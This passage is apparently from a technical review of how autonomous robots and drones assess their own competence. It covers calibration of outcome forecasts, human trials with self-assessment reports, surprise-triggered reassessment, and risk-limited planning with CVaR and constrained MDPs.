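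The battery scores show that a favourable label can leave considerable risk. In calm air, the remaining charge averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If the distribution were roughly bell-shaped, about three runs in ten would end below 40%, yet GOA at that threshold would be about 0.59, or "very good". An operator who needs the reserve to get the drone home would probably want to know how often the charge falls that low.

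The timing results are inconsistent. Conlon and colleagues report a GOA of 1 in both winds for every threshold after 20 seconds, which would require every run to arrive in time. But they also state that the drone in the wind sometimes reached its first target only in the last few seconds of the mission. An invented set of 24 arrivals at 14 seconds and one at 55 matches the mean of 16 seconds and spread of 8 seconds they report for the wind, but its GOA at a threshold of 20 seconds is 0.66. That score would still be labeled "very good", but it would not indicate certainty that the drone arrives in time.

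Some windy runs visited no targets, so they had no arrival time. The scale runs from 0 to 60 seconds and has no class for "never". If the calculation left those runs out, the score would describe only the flights that reached a target. An extra class, ranked worse than 60 seconds, would allow the score to include them.

Separate scores also don't show how often a single flight meets all the standards. If 60% of flights keep enough battery and 60% visit enough targets, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A share near 20% is plausible if the drone saves battery by skipping targets. To find the true share, the evaluator has to check both standards in each rollout, or rank combinations of outcomes as classes, which GOA permits.

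### Where the rollouts came from, and how many there were

Conlon and colleagues' diagram of the method shows trajectories coming from the learned world model, but in their description of the experiment, the 25 rollouts come from the Gazebo simulation. In an earlier passage on methods, too, the planner chooses the actions and Gazebo supplies the transitions. The reported scores therefore most likely come from Gazebo, with the learned model only helping the planner choose commands.

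If Gazebo produced the outcomes, the scores summarise how the drone performed in the simulator it trained in. They are not evidence that the learned model can forecast a whole mission. The model was trained to predict ten seconds ahead, but a mission lasts sixty, and errors can accumulate at every step. Whether or not Gazebo produced the outcomes, Conlon and colleagues did not compare the assessment with a separate set of flights.

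The number of rollouts is also small. Even 25 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11%, so the score of 1 for three targets in calm air doesn't exclude an occasional bad flight. More runs in the same conditions wouldn't test gusts or other wind directions, because every windy run had the same constant wind. The 25 trajectories differ in starting orientation, starting velocity and the planner's random choices.

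Computing time did not require this choice. On a laptop, generating a set of trajectories took 46.7 seconds on average, and analysing it took half a millisecond. At that rate, the 149 clean runs needed to support a 2% limit would take less than five minutes, and the 2,995 needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about an hour and a half. An operator could wait that long when planning the next day's flight, but not when reassessing a drone in the air.

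### Comparing forecasts with results

An outcome assessment is a forecast, and the way to check it is to compare it with attempts that did not contribute to it. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the result:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fₙ − oₙ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fₙ is the forecast for attempt n, and oₙ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose a drone succeeds on 80% of flights. Forecasting 80% each time gives a squared error of 0.04 on successes and 0.64 on failures, for an average of 0.16. Forecasting certain success gives an average of 0.20, and forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The accurate probability has the lowest expected score, so exaggerating or hedging can't improve it.

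Israelsen and colleagues stress that the Brier score measures the accuracy of the forecast, not the drone's performance. A forecast of a 0% chance of success for a drone that always fails gets a perfect score of 0. GOA is not generally a probability, so the evaluator should calculate the Brier score from the share of rollouts that meet the threshold.

In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) made this comparison for two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, and pushing a ball to a target with a jointed arm. Their world model has a memory of earlier steps and generates many possible futures from one starting point. One of the models they compared it with has no memory and assumes that the error at each step follows a bell curve.

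They also plotted a calibration curve for the arm, which compares each forecast probability with how often success followed. If a model is calibrated, success follows about 80% of its 80% forecasts. The model with memory was the best calibrated, while the simpler one produced too many forecasts near 0 or 1. The same rollouts also gave probabilities for several outcomes, such as an 83% chance that the ball would arrive within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it would move faster than 0.8 metres per second.

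Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, studied a drone simulated in Gazebo that had to reach a location in a given time. It carried a payload whose mass the world model could not observe. To separate chance in the environment from ignorance due to limited data, they trained several networks on the same flights and measured how much their forecasts differed. They then trained another network to learn the remaining difference between the forecasts and the observed flights. The table gives Brier scores from both studies.

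| Task | Best model | Model with bell-shaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (2022) | 0.145 | 0.218 |
| Arm and ball (2022) | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| Drone, more training data (2023) | 0.190 | 0.712 |
| Drone, less training data (2023) | 0.245 | 0.782 |

The new method had the lowest (best) score in every test, but the drone scores are less impressive in absolute terms. With less training data, the best model scored 0.245 over 250 scenarios, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The simpler model scored far worse than 0.25, so it must often have been confident and wrong. An operator could not safely base a strict limit on either model's forecasts.

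More recent world models generate video of what a robot's actions would lead to, so that developers can test a policy without running the robot. When these models are wrong, they often predict success for actions that would fail, which can be dangerous in outcome assessment. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful demonstrations, executed the altered versions to see which failed, and used published world models to predict the results. On one set of simulated robot-arm tasks, a model gave 79% of 484 failing action sequences a predicted value above 0.5, the cut-off for success.

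Further training on verified failures and successes reduced that figure to 30%, though the share of successful sequences that the model marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also marked 99% of successful ones as failures. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether a model can tell success from failure, as well as how optimistic it is.

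*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six robot policies, each over 90 sessions. This is useful for ranking policies, but it doesn't establish that the predicted rates are correct. If a world model added 20 percentage points to every success rate, the correlation would be perfect, but policies that should fail an acceptance standard would still pass. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks look easier than they were on real robots.

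*DreamTrue* (2026) measures the error in the rates themselves. Its baseline model tended to show the task as completed when the robot had failed to grasp an object. Extra training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of that size may be small enough for choosing between a policy that succeeds half the time and one that rarely succeeds, but it is more than three times a 2% failure limit.

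### Outcomes that nobody listed

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast covers only the outcomes that the evaluator has chosen. Conlon and colleagues describe the drone's goal as visiting as many targets as possible while keeping a safe altitude and conserving battery. When they break this goal into outcomes to assess, they leave out altitude and add the time to the first target. They don't report a crash rate for either wind condition. A drone that visited three targets and then hit the ground would still meet a three-target standard, and the crash would not change its time to the first target.

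The reward function gives little protection either. The crash term has a size of 0.01, a thousandth of the 10 points for a target. Conlon and colleagues describe it as a penalty, so the planner should subtract it. If it applied in every second of the mission, it would subtract only 0.6 points, or 6% of one target. An early crash also loses more points indirectly, because a drone on the ground can't visit more targets, but this loss disappears as time runs out. In the final second, a one-in-a-thousand chance of another target would be enough to offset the penalty for a certain crash.

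This omission would be easy to fix. The rollouts already record altitude, so an evaluator could count crashes in the existing trajectories and set a separate limit on them. The study extends *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2022), which did assess altitude, examining how well the drone could hold a given height.

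Examining failed runs as well as counting them can reveal other outcomes missing from the evaluator's list. *PlayWorld* (2026) compares how often each type of failure occurs in a world model and on a real robot, and finds that the two distributions are broadly similar. But with 20 real runs per policy, a type of failure that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of never appearing, so the evaluator may not know to add it.

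An outcome that the simulator does not represent is harder to find. The drone's 18 state variables include the air temperature and the mass of the payload, but not people on the ground or other aircraft, so no number of rollouts would produce a collision with either. DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked researchers in its competency-aware machine learning programme to measure "coverage", meaning whether an assessment captures every influence on a system's competence. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for the related problem of determining whether a task model represents everything the user cares about. They suggest that language models might help by questioning users about their goals before anyone builds the task model.

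## Human supervisors: whether the assessments improve decisions to deploy

The drone study had no operators, so it could not show whether people make better decisions when they receive an outcome assessment. Two online trials have tested this. In one, 255 people decided whether to dispatch the delivery truck, and in the other, 155 people shared control of a simulated robot. In both, people did better with reports than without, but neither trial established how much of the benefit came from the reports' accuracy.

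### Dispatching the truck

Brett Israelsen ran the truck trial for his 2019 doctoral thesis. He recruited paid participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant was given 40 delivery problems and decided only whether to send the truck out. Different groups saw the outcome score, the solver-quality score, both or neither, with the numbers converted to points on a rating scale.

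According to Israelsen and Ahmed's summary, giving participants either report, or both together, had a strong positive effect on the total delivery score and a weaker positive effect on stated trust. Participants took about as long to decide with reports as without them. The summary omits effect sizes, numbers of successful deliveries, and how pay depended on the decisions.

A participant can score higher with fewer deliveries if the penalty for failure is large enough. Suppose that 20 of the 40 problems are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and 20 are hard, with a 10% chance. If each success earns a point and each failure loses one, a participant who always sends the truck can expect 20 deliveries, 20 failures and a score of 0. A participant who uses accurate reports to hold the truck back on the hard problems can expect 18 deliveries, 2 failures and a score of 16. But if each failure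 loses only a tenth of a point, always sending the truck scores slightly higher, 18 against 17.8.

The trial also doesn't show what the participants contributed. A program could have sent the truck whenever the outcome score exceeded a cut-off. People improve on such a rule only if they have information or abilities that the system lacks.

### Real reports and random ones

In the second trial, reported in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), Mechanical Turk participants had to get a robot across a grid to a goal. They could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the task. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Debris could push the robot into a neighbouring square, but only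 under automatic control.

To produce a report, the software simulated the robot's policy 100 times, scored the returns against a threshold of 0, and converted the score to one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The label therefore reflected terrain that the participant could not yet see. Some participants received these reports, while others received labels that the software picked at random. Some robots followed the optimal policy, and others moved at random half the time. Every participant also did some tasks without a report.

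Each task started with 5 bonus points. A failure cost all 5, aborting cost 3, and every manual move cost 0.1.

Participants failed significantly less often with real reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But their test statistic, 19.8 from 904 tasks, gives a V of about 0.15, which is closer to what statisticians usually call small. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each participant did several, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Participants aborted more tasks when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably abandoned tasks rather than successes.

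The reports did not significantly raise trust, but better driving raised it by about one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suggest that their questionnaire, which asks about the robot's reliability and capability, may not capture trust in the robot's assessment of itself. They later cited a companion paper, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), as evidence that reports improve both performance and trust.

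The researchers measured reliance by comparing how many moves the robot and the participant each made. Participants did more of the driving after a report of "bad" or "very bad" than after a better one, and they tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. A false "very good" report could therefore lead a supervisor to leave the robot in control on dangerous terrain.

Conlon and colleagues plot the failure rate for random reports but do not test whether it differs from the rate for real ones. Without that test, they cannot rule out that part of the benefit comes from receiving warnings, whether or not the warnings are accurate. Two of the five labels are warnings, so random labels would warn participants on about 40% of tasks. If a warning makes people take over and drive carefully, even random reports could reduce failures.

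Some of the real reports may also have been wrong. Conlon and colleagues describe simulating the optimal policy but mention no separate simulations for the robots that moved at random half the time. If they ran none, the reports overstated how well those robots would drive.

### The threshold behind the label

Participants saw a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The sentence did not include the threshold, which the researchers had fixed at a return of 0. The robot earned 100 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move, so a return of at least 0 meant arriving within 100 moves.

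This standard may not match what the supervisor stands to gain or lose. Suppose the robot has an even chance of reaching the goal after 30 moves or falling into a crater after 30. The returns are 70 and −130, and by the truck's formula the score is −0.3, which the study labels "bad". Yet a participant who lets the robot drive can expect 2.5 bonus points, while one who aborts keeps only 2. Someone who treats "bad" as a reason to abort will earn less on average. (The formula that Conlon and colleagues print can never give a negative score, although participants did receive "bad" and "very bad" reports, so their software presumably used a different version.)

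The same labels also stand for different scores in different studies. If success and failure are the only results and are weighted equally, "very good" requires a success rate of 87.5% in this trial but only 75% in the drone study. A supervisor who learned the labels on one system would misjudge the other. Adding the threshold and the estimated success rate to the report would prevent this mistake.

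### Repeating the assessment during a task

An assessment made before the start can go out of date when the surroundings change. Repeating it continuously would solve this, but simulation is often too slow. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, therefore developed a method that repeats the assessment only when something unexpected happens:

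1. Before the start, the robot simulates the task, reports an outcome assessment, and stores the range of states it expects at each time step.
2. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that moment and computes a surprise index for each variable that the designer has chosen to monitor.
3. If the lowest index falls below a limit, δ, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state, using what it now knows about its surroundings. It reports a new assessment and replaces the stored predictions.
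4. If the index stays above the limit, the robot continues without a new assessment.

The surprise index is the total probability, according to the model, of everything less likely than what the robot observed:

SI(e) = Σ p(x), summed over all x for which p(x) < p(e)

For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a low value means a large surprise. Suppose the model predicts zero, one, two, three or four craters with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.20. If it sees three, the index is 0.01, which is below a limit of 0.05 and would trigger a new assessment.

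A low index doesn't prove that the model is wrong. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) points out that rare events are generally difficult to distinguish from events that the model explains badly. Even with a perfect model, a continuous variable has an index below 0.05 in 5% of checks. At one check per second, that averages three false alarms a minute.

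Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations. No human supervised the robot, which chose the destination with the best assessment. It made 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, repeating the assessment was no better than doing it once. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, the robot made significantly more deliveries with repeated assessments, because it could switch destinations.

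In a second experiment, the assessment also improved when obstacles disappeared. A supervisor could respond to such a report by returning control to the robot. However, the robot's model matched the simulator except for the new obstacles, so the test did not include errors in how the model predicted movement.

### Tests on a physical robot

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon and colleagues then tried the method on a small wheeled robot. Sandbags made the ground uneven in some runs, and a cardboard box blocked the path in others. The table gives the lowest surprise index, averaged over 20 runs per condition. In simulation, an area that slowed the robot and disturbed its movement replaced the sandbags, and a wall replaced the box.

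| Condition | Simulated robot | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model includes the difficult ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Model omits the difficult ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Model omits the blocked path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index fell in the conditions where it should have, though less sharply on the physical robot. If a model predicts the right amount of variation, the index for a single continuous variable averages 0.5, and the lowest of three such indices has a lower average. The averages of about 0.9 in the first row therefore suggest that the predictions were spread much more widely than the robot's actual positions.

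Wide predictions reduce false alarms but delay real ones. Conlon and colleagues tested different limits in simulation, with a minimum variance equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1 metre. With that spread and a limit of 0.05, the robot must be about 2 metres from its expected position to trigger a new assessment, in an area of only 4 by 10 metres.

Raising the limit made the robot reassess more often, which took more computing time but improved accuracy, measured as agreement with an assessment repeated at every step. This measure doesn't show whether either assessment correctly predicted the robot's arrival.

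Each surprise check took about 3 milliseconds, but a new outcome assessment took 46 seconds on average. The robot had 60 seconds to reach the goal, but the researchers stopped the clock while the robot ran its simulations. Each assessment used only ten rollouts, and ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

In ten demonstration runs with a human supervisor, the box blocked the robot, which then reported "very bad confidence" of reaching the goal within 100 seconds. The supervisor steered it around the box. After a new assessment, the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip on its own. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew the scenario in advance, and there were no runs without reports for comparison. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it provides no evidence that the reports improved the supervisor's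 decisions.

### When the model cannot represent the problem

A new assessment helps only if the robot can add the cause of the surprise to its model. Suppose the camera does not detect a glass door blocking the path. The robot stops making progress, the surprise index falls, and the robot repeats its simulations. But the simulated path has no door, so the new report may again be "very good".

Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the robot can detect and understand obstacles. In their tests, coded markers on the box made this easy. Their display showed the supervisor both the outcome label and how well the model matched the observations. A poor match gives the supervisor a reason to distrust a favourable forecast.

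*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, developed at Brigham Young University, that checks whether the assumptions behind a robot's decision-making algorithms hold and doesn't need to simulate the obstacle. A navigation program might depend, for example, on the wheels gripping the floor and the camera image being sharp. The designer lists such assumptions and writes a check for each, along with checks on the robot's progress. As the robot works, an algorithm compares the pattern of results with records of earlier runs to estimate how far performance will depart from normal. The robot then compares this estimate with a performance standard.

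Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and on a physical robot that arranged coloured blocks. In some tests, they changed the robot's hardware or surroundings partway through a task. They report that the method predicted performance accurately.

Assumption-alignment tracking could predict failure at the glass door if earlier runs included similar stoppages, even though the robot has no model of the glass. It could also detect a blurred camera before the robot left its expected path, whereas a surprise index that monitors only position would not change until the robot's movement did. But assumption-alignment tracking can miss a broken assumption that nobody listed, unless the fault also affects the progress checks, and its estimates depend on relevant earlier runs. The surprise index needs neither a list of assumptions nor examples of failure, and it responds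 to any cause that moves a monitored variable far enough from its predicted value.

Cao and colleagues recommend studying how to combine assumption-alignment tracking with FaMSeC. They also acknowledge that assumption-alignment tracking takes effort that designers could instead spend on making the robot better at its task.

*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that estimates whether the first is correct. This more directly addresses the danger of a mistaken report given with high confidence, though the second assessment can be wrong too.

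### From online trials to field studies

The online trials are a limited guide to how professional operators would behave. In the robot trial, participants had one practice round, then did short tasks in which they lost a few bonus points for a mistake. Experienced operators might recognise a bad report because they know the terrain, or might rely on reports more when watching several robots. A longer trial would show whether people stop following a robot whose reports are repeatedly wrong.

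More realistic studies have begun. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes an experiment in which 21 people worked with a physical robot that explored an area and updated its assessment along the way. The researchers wanted to know whether the assessments helped participants divide their attention between the robot and their other tasks, but the description gives no results. *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025) describes research at the Mars Desert Research Station, a simulated Mars base in Utah.

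A field study that compared failures under accurate reports, random reports and no reports could settle the question that the 2022 trial left open. It would need a fourth group, whose robot gives confident reports based on an outdated map, to test the danger of a wrong model.

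## A robot among obstacles: planning with limits on risk

In the cases so far, someone assessed a policy after a planner or a learning algorithm had produced it. If the policy failed the assessment, the supervisor could only cancel or change the task, or take over. Another approach is to give the planner the standard, so that it searches for an acceptable policy from the start. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) did this in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* for a simulated robot that crosses a field of obstacles, where the shortest paths carry the highest risk of collision.

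### The grid and its costs

The field is a grid of 64 by 53 cells, 80 of which contain obstacles. The robot's destination is at least 48 moves from its starting point. At each step the robot chooses one of the four neighbouring cells to move to, but with probability 0.05 it moves to a random neighbour instead. Each move costs 1, for fuel. Hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the mission. Lower total costs are better.

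The discount factor is 0.95, so arriving after n moves costs 20(1 − 0.95^n), which is always below 20. A collision after n moves brings the total to 20(1 + 0.95^n), which is always above 20, so every collision ranks below every arrival. But the gap between a collision and an arrival after the same number of moves shrinks from 40 at the start to about 3.4 after 48 moves. Avoiding a late collision therefore lowers the total cost much less than avoiding an early one, although the owner of a wrecked robot would hardly care when the collision happened. Chow and colleagues chose this penalty partly because a higher one takes more computing.

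### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases, where α is called the risk level. At α = 1, this fraction includes every case, so CVaR is the ordinary average. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst outcome.

Of the two delivery routes, route A always returns 4, so its CVaR is 4 at every risk level. On route B, the worst 10% of cases are exactly the captures, so its CVaR at the 10% level is −40. The worst 20% are half captures and half successes, so its CVaR at that level is −15. For any risk level α of at least 10%, route B's CVaR is 10 − 5/α, which reaches 4 when α is 5/6. A planner that maximises CVaR therefore takes route A when α is below 5/6 (about 83%) and route B when α is above it.

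For a return R, the general formula is

CVaR = max over z of { z − E[max(z − R, 0)]/α }

The expectation is the first-order lower partial moment with z as its threshold. The evaluator chooses α, and the formula determines z. For route B at α = 0.2, the best z is 10. The average shortfall from 10 is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the formula gives 10 − 5/0.2 = −15.

Value at risk (VaR) is a simpler measure, the return that a policy reaches or exceeds in all but the worst fraction α of outcomes. At 10% it is 4 for route A and 10 for route B, so the route with the captures ranks higher, and it would even if the penalty for a capture were 4,000. However, VaR is easier to estimate. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, simulated a decision-maker using 1,000 samples from each of two options to pick the one with the better 10% figure. With heavy-tailed rewards, the decision-maker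 was right more often when using VaR than when using CVaR, which depends on the few most extreme samples.

### Planning against an adversary

Ordinary planning stores one value for each state and computes it from the values of the states that can follow. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this method fails for CVaR. Whether a result belongs to the worst 10% depends on what could have happened on other paths, and the current state contains no information about those paths.

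Chow and colleagues therefore stored a value V(x, y) for each cell x and each risk level y. With C for the cost of a move and P for the transition probabilities, the planner repeats this update until the values settle:

V(x, y) = min over actions a of { C(x, a) + γ max over ξ of Σ ξ(x′) P(x′|x, a) V(x′, yξ(x′)) }

The inner maximum can be read as the work of an adversary who changes the odds of the next move. The adversary multiplies the probability of each next cell x′ by a factor ξ(x′) of at most 1/y, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. Raising a probability uses up part of the adversary's budget for later increases. If y is 0.2 and the adversary doubles the chance of a slip, y becomes 0.4 after that slip, and the adversary can multiply later probabilities by at most 2.5 in total. When y reaches 1, the adversary has no budget left and can't change the odds.

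Chow and colleagues proved that the CVaR of a policy equals its average cost against the worst such adversary. At α = 0.11, the adversary can make any path about nine times as likely as the model predicts. Because y can take any value between 0 and 1, they computed V at 21 values of y for each cell and interpolated between them. The computation took about two hours.

As they lowered α, the path became slightly longer and the collision probability fell. They then tested two policies on inaccurate maps, where each obstacle had a 50% chance of shifting to a neighbouring cell after the planner had finished. They made 20 such maps and ran both policies 20 times on each map.

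| | Ordinary average (α = 1) | Risk-averse (α = 0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs out of 400 | More than 120 | 5 |
| Average cost of successful runs | 18.137 | 18.878 |

The difference in cost is only 4%, but discounting hides much of the detour. By the formula for arrivals, it corresponds to about ten extra moves, or a fifth of the journey. (The lower figure is less than the 18.3 that even 48 moves would cost, so the reported averages can't follow the description exactly.)

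The cautious policy probably coped with shifted obstacles because a path that leaves room for slips also leaves room for errors in the map. The theorem about the adversary does not explain this result, because the adversary can only multiply probabilities. Where the map shows an empty cell, the chance of a collision is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero.

Five failures in 400 runs is a rate of 1.25%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 2.6%, so an owner with a 2% limit could not approve the policy on this evidence. The bound also assumes that the runs were independent, but the 20 runs on each map shared the same obstacles. The risk level of 0.11 did not guarantee any particular collision rate, so Chow and colleagues had to run the policy to find the rate.

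### An error that made policies look safer

Chow and colleagues claimed that their method would find the best policy if the risk levels were spaced finely enough. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the method can miss the best policy however fine the spacing. Their counterexample can be retold as a delivery. A road is clear or blocked with equal probability. If it is clear, the vehicle earns 10. If it is blocked, the vehicle can turn back and earn 0, or take a detour that earns 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. The owner wants the highest average earnings over the worst half of cases.

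| Plan if the road is blocked | Possible returns | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back | 0 (50%), 10 (50%) | 0 |
| Take the detour | −50 (20%), 10 (50%), 100 (30%) | −14 |

The best plan is to turn back, which scores 0, but the algorithm returns 4 because it gets the order of the choices wrong. It picks the better action separately for each way the adversary might change the odds, so the adversary does best by making the road blocked 60% of the time, where both plans score 4. A real policy has to be chosen before the adversary moves. If that policy is to turn back, the adversary blocks the road every time, and the score is 0.

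Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the value this method calculates for a policy is never worse than the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. If the owner had required an average of at least 2 over the worst half, the planner would have reported 4, although no policy could exceed 0. According to Hau and colleagues, researchers had by then built several algorithms on the same claim and applied one to motion planning for automated vehicles. The same recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the stored risk level, so evaluating the finished policy separately would have exposed the error in the example.

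The collision counts on the grid are unaffected, because they come from running the policy, not from the planner's values. But the cautious path may not have been the best for its risk level.

An older method, which Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published in 2011, avoids the problem. It stores the total reward so far instead of a risk level. The planner fixes a threshold z, finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall below z, and repeats this for other thresholds. The drawback is that the running total can take a very wide range of values. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this method and shows that such a policy never needs to choose actions at random.

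The planner then has to solve the problem again for each risk level. Chow and colleagues had hoped to compute the policies for every level in one calculation, but Godbout and Durand found a task where this is impossible. In that task, the best plans for risk levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with the same stored level, but each requires a different action there.

### A cap on captures

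An owner who cares about captures may prefer to limit them directly. A constrained MDP does this by adding a second quantity to the task and a limit on its average total. The planner then maximises the average return among policies that stay within the limit. If the second quantity is 1 for a capture and 0 otherwise, its average total is the probability of capture. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard treatment of constrained MDPs.

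Suppose the owner caps the capture rate at 2%, and the vehicle takes route B on a fraction q of its trips. The capture rate is 0.1q, so q can be at most 0.2. The average return is 4(1 − q) + 5q, which rises with q. The best policy therefore takes route B with probability 0.2 and has an average return of 4.2. If roadworks close route A, no policy meets the cap, and the solver reports that the problem has no solution.

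A designer may object that raising the penalty for capture would achieve the same result more simply. Here, the equivalent increase is 10, from 40 to 50.

| | Route A | Route B | B one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 4 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Runs that end in capture | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Average of the worst 10% | 4 | −40 | −4.8 |
| Average return with the extra penalty of 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

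The vehicle always takes route B if the extra penalty is below 10, and always takes route A if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the two routes and every mixture of them are equally good, so the reward alone does not select the mixture over the other policies, including always taking route B, which breaks the limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the required policy. Its method continually adjusts the penalty while the system operates. On the two routes, the vehicle could raise the penalty after each trip on B, whose risk exceeds the cap by 8 percentage points, and lower it after each trip on A, whose risk is 2 points under the cap. One trip on B then raises the penalty by as much as four trips on A lower it. The vehicle takes B whenever the penalty is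 below 10, so over time it takes B on one trip in five.

The objection is partly right. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that penalizing whole runs that exceed a limit can be equivalent to constraining VaR or CVaR, and that an infinite penalty amounts to banning such runs. But the designer still has to find the penalty that corresponds to the limit the owner wants.

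The mixture meets the 2% cap only before the vehicle randomly picks its route. If it picks route B, the risk is 10%, and a dispatcher who assessed the trip then would cancel it.

### Exact probabilities from a known model

Engineers who verify hardware and software often write a standard as a probability threshold, such as "reach the goal without collision with probability at least 0.95". A model checker is a program that calculates whether a known MDP meets such a standard.

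For a fixed policy, the calculation gives the goal a value of 1 and every obstacle a value of 0. The value of any other state is the average of the values of the states that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. This produces one equation per state, and the program solves them together. Suppose a robot trying to pass between two obstacles gets through with probability 0.90, stays where it is with probability 0.08 and hits an obstacle with probability 0.02. Its chance p of eventually passing safely satisfies p = 0.90 + 0.08p, so p is about 0.978. A course with two such gaps has a success probability of 0.957 and meets the requirement, but a third gap lowers the probability to 0.936, which is too low.

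To find the best policy, the program uses the action with the highest value in each state. If even the best policy falls short of 0.95, the task is too risky, and a better solver won't help. Rollouts of a single policy can't establish this. The calculation also has no sampling error, so the evaluator doesn't need 149 clean runs to support a 2% limit. But like a simulated run, it is only as accurate as the model.

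The number of states soon limits this method. The grid has 3,312 free cells, which the program can handle easily. If a second robot moves among the same obstacles, the program has to consider each pair of positions, about 11 million states. A third robot makes it about 36 billion. The survey drone's state has 18 variables, and even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10^18 combinations. For systems of this size, evaluators usually go back to simulated runs and their statistical bounds.

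### Learning the whole distribution

A system that has no usable model can learn from experience. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced distributional reinforcement learning, in which the system learns the distribution of returns for each action as well as their average. If Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′, a′)

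where r is the next reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Each update takes the distribution predicted for the next state, shrinks it by γ and shifts it by the reward. If the vehicle pays a toll of 1 before it enters route B, and there is no discounting, returns of 10 and −40 become 9 and −41 with the same probabilities.

The original algorithm stored a probability for each of 51 evenly spaced returns in a fixed range and treated any return outside the range as the nearest endpoint. If the range stopped at −10, a capture worth −40 would count as −10. With a suitable range, an evaluator could read the chance of missing a threshold from the learned distribution. That chance would still be the system's own estimate, and the system would have no basis for predicting a capture if its training data contained none.

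A system that learns the distribution isn't necessarily cautious, since it may still choose the action with the highest average, as the 2017 algorithm did. Later algorithms choose the action with the best CVaR at each step, but this doesn't reliably limit the risk of the whole run. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that such methods learn a policy that is optimal neither for the CVaR of the total return nor for CVaR applied again at every step.

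Spooner and Savani's training method builds the standard into the objective instead. It maximises the average return minus a multiple of the estimated lower partial moment, and raises the multiple while the estimate exceeds its limit. Because the method uses an upper bound on the shortfall, it tends to err in the safe direction, though it may reject some acceptable policies. The values in Chow and colleagues' algorithm err in the other direction.

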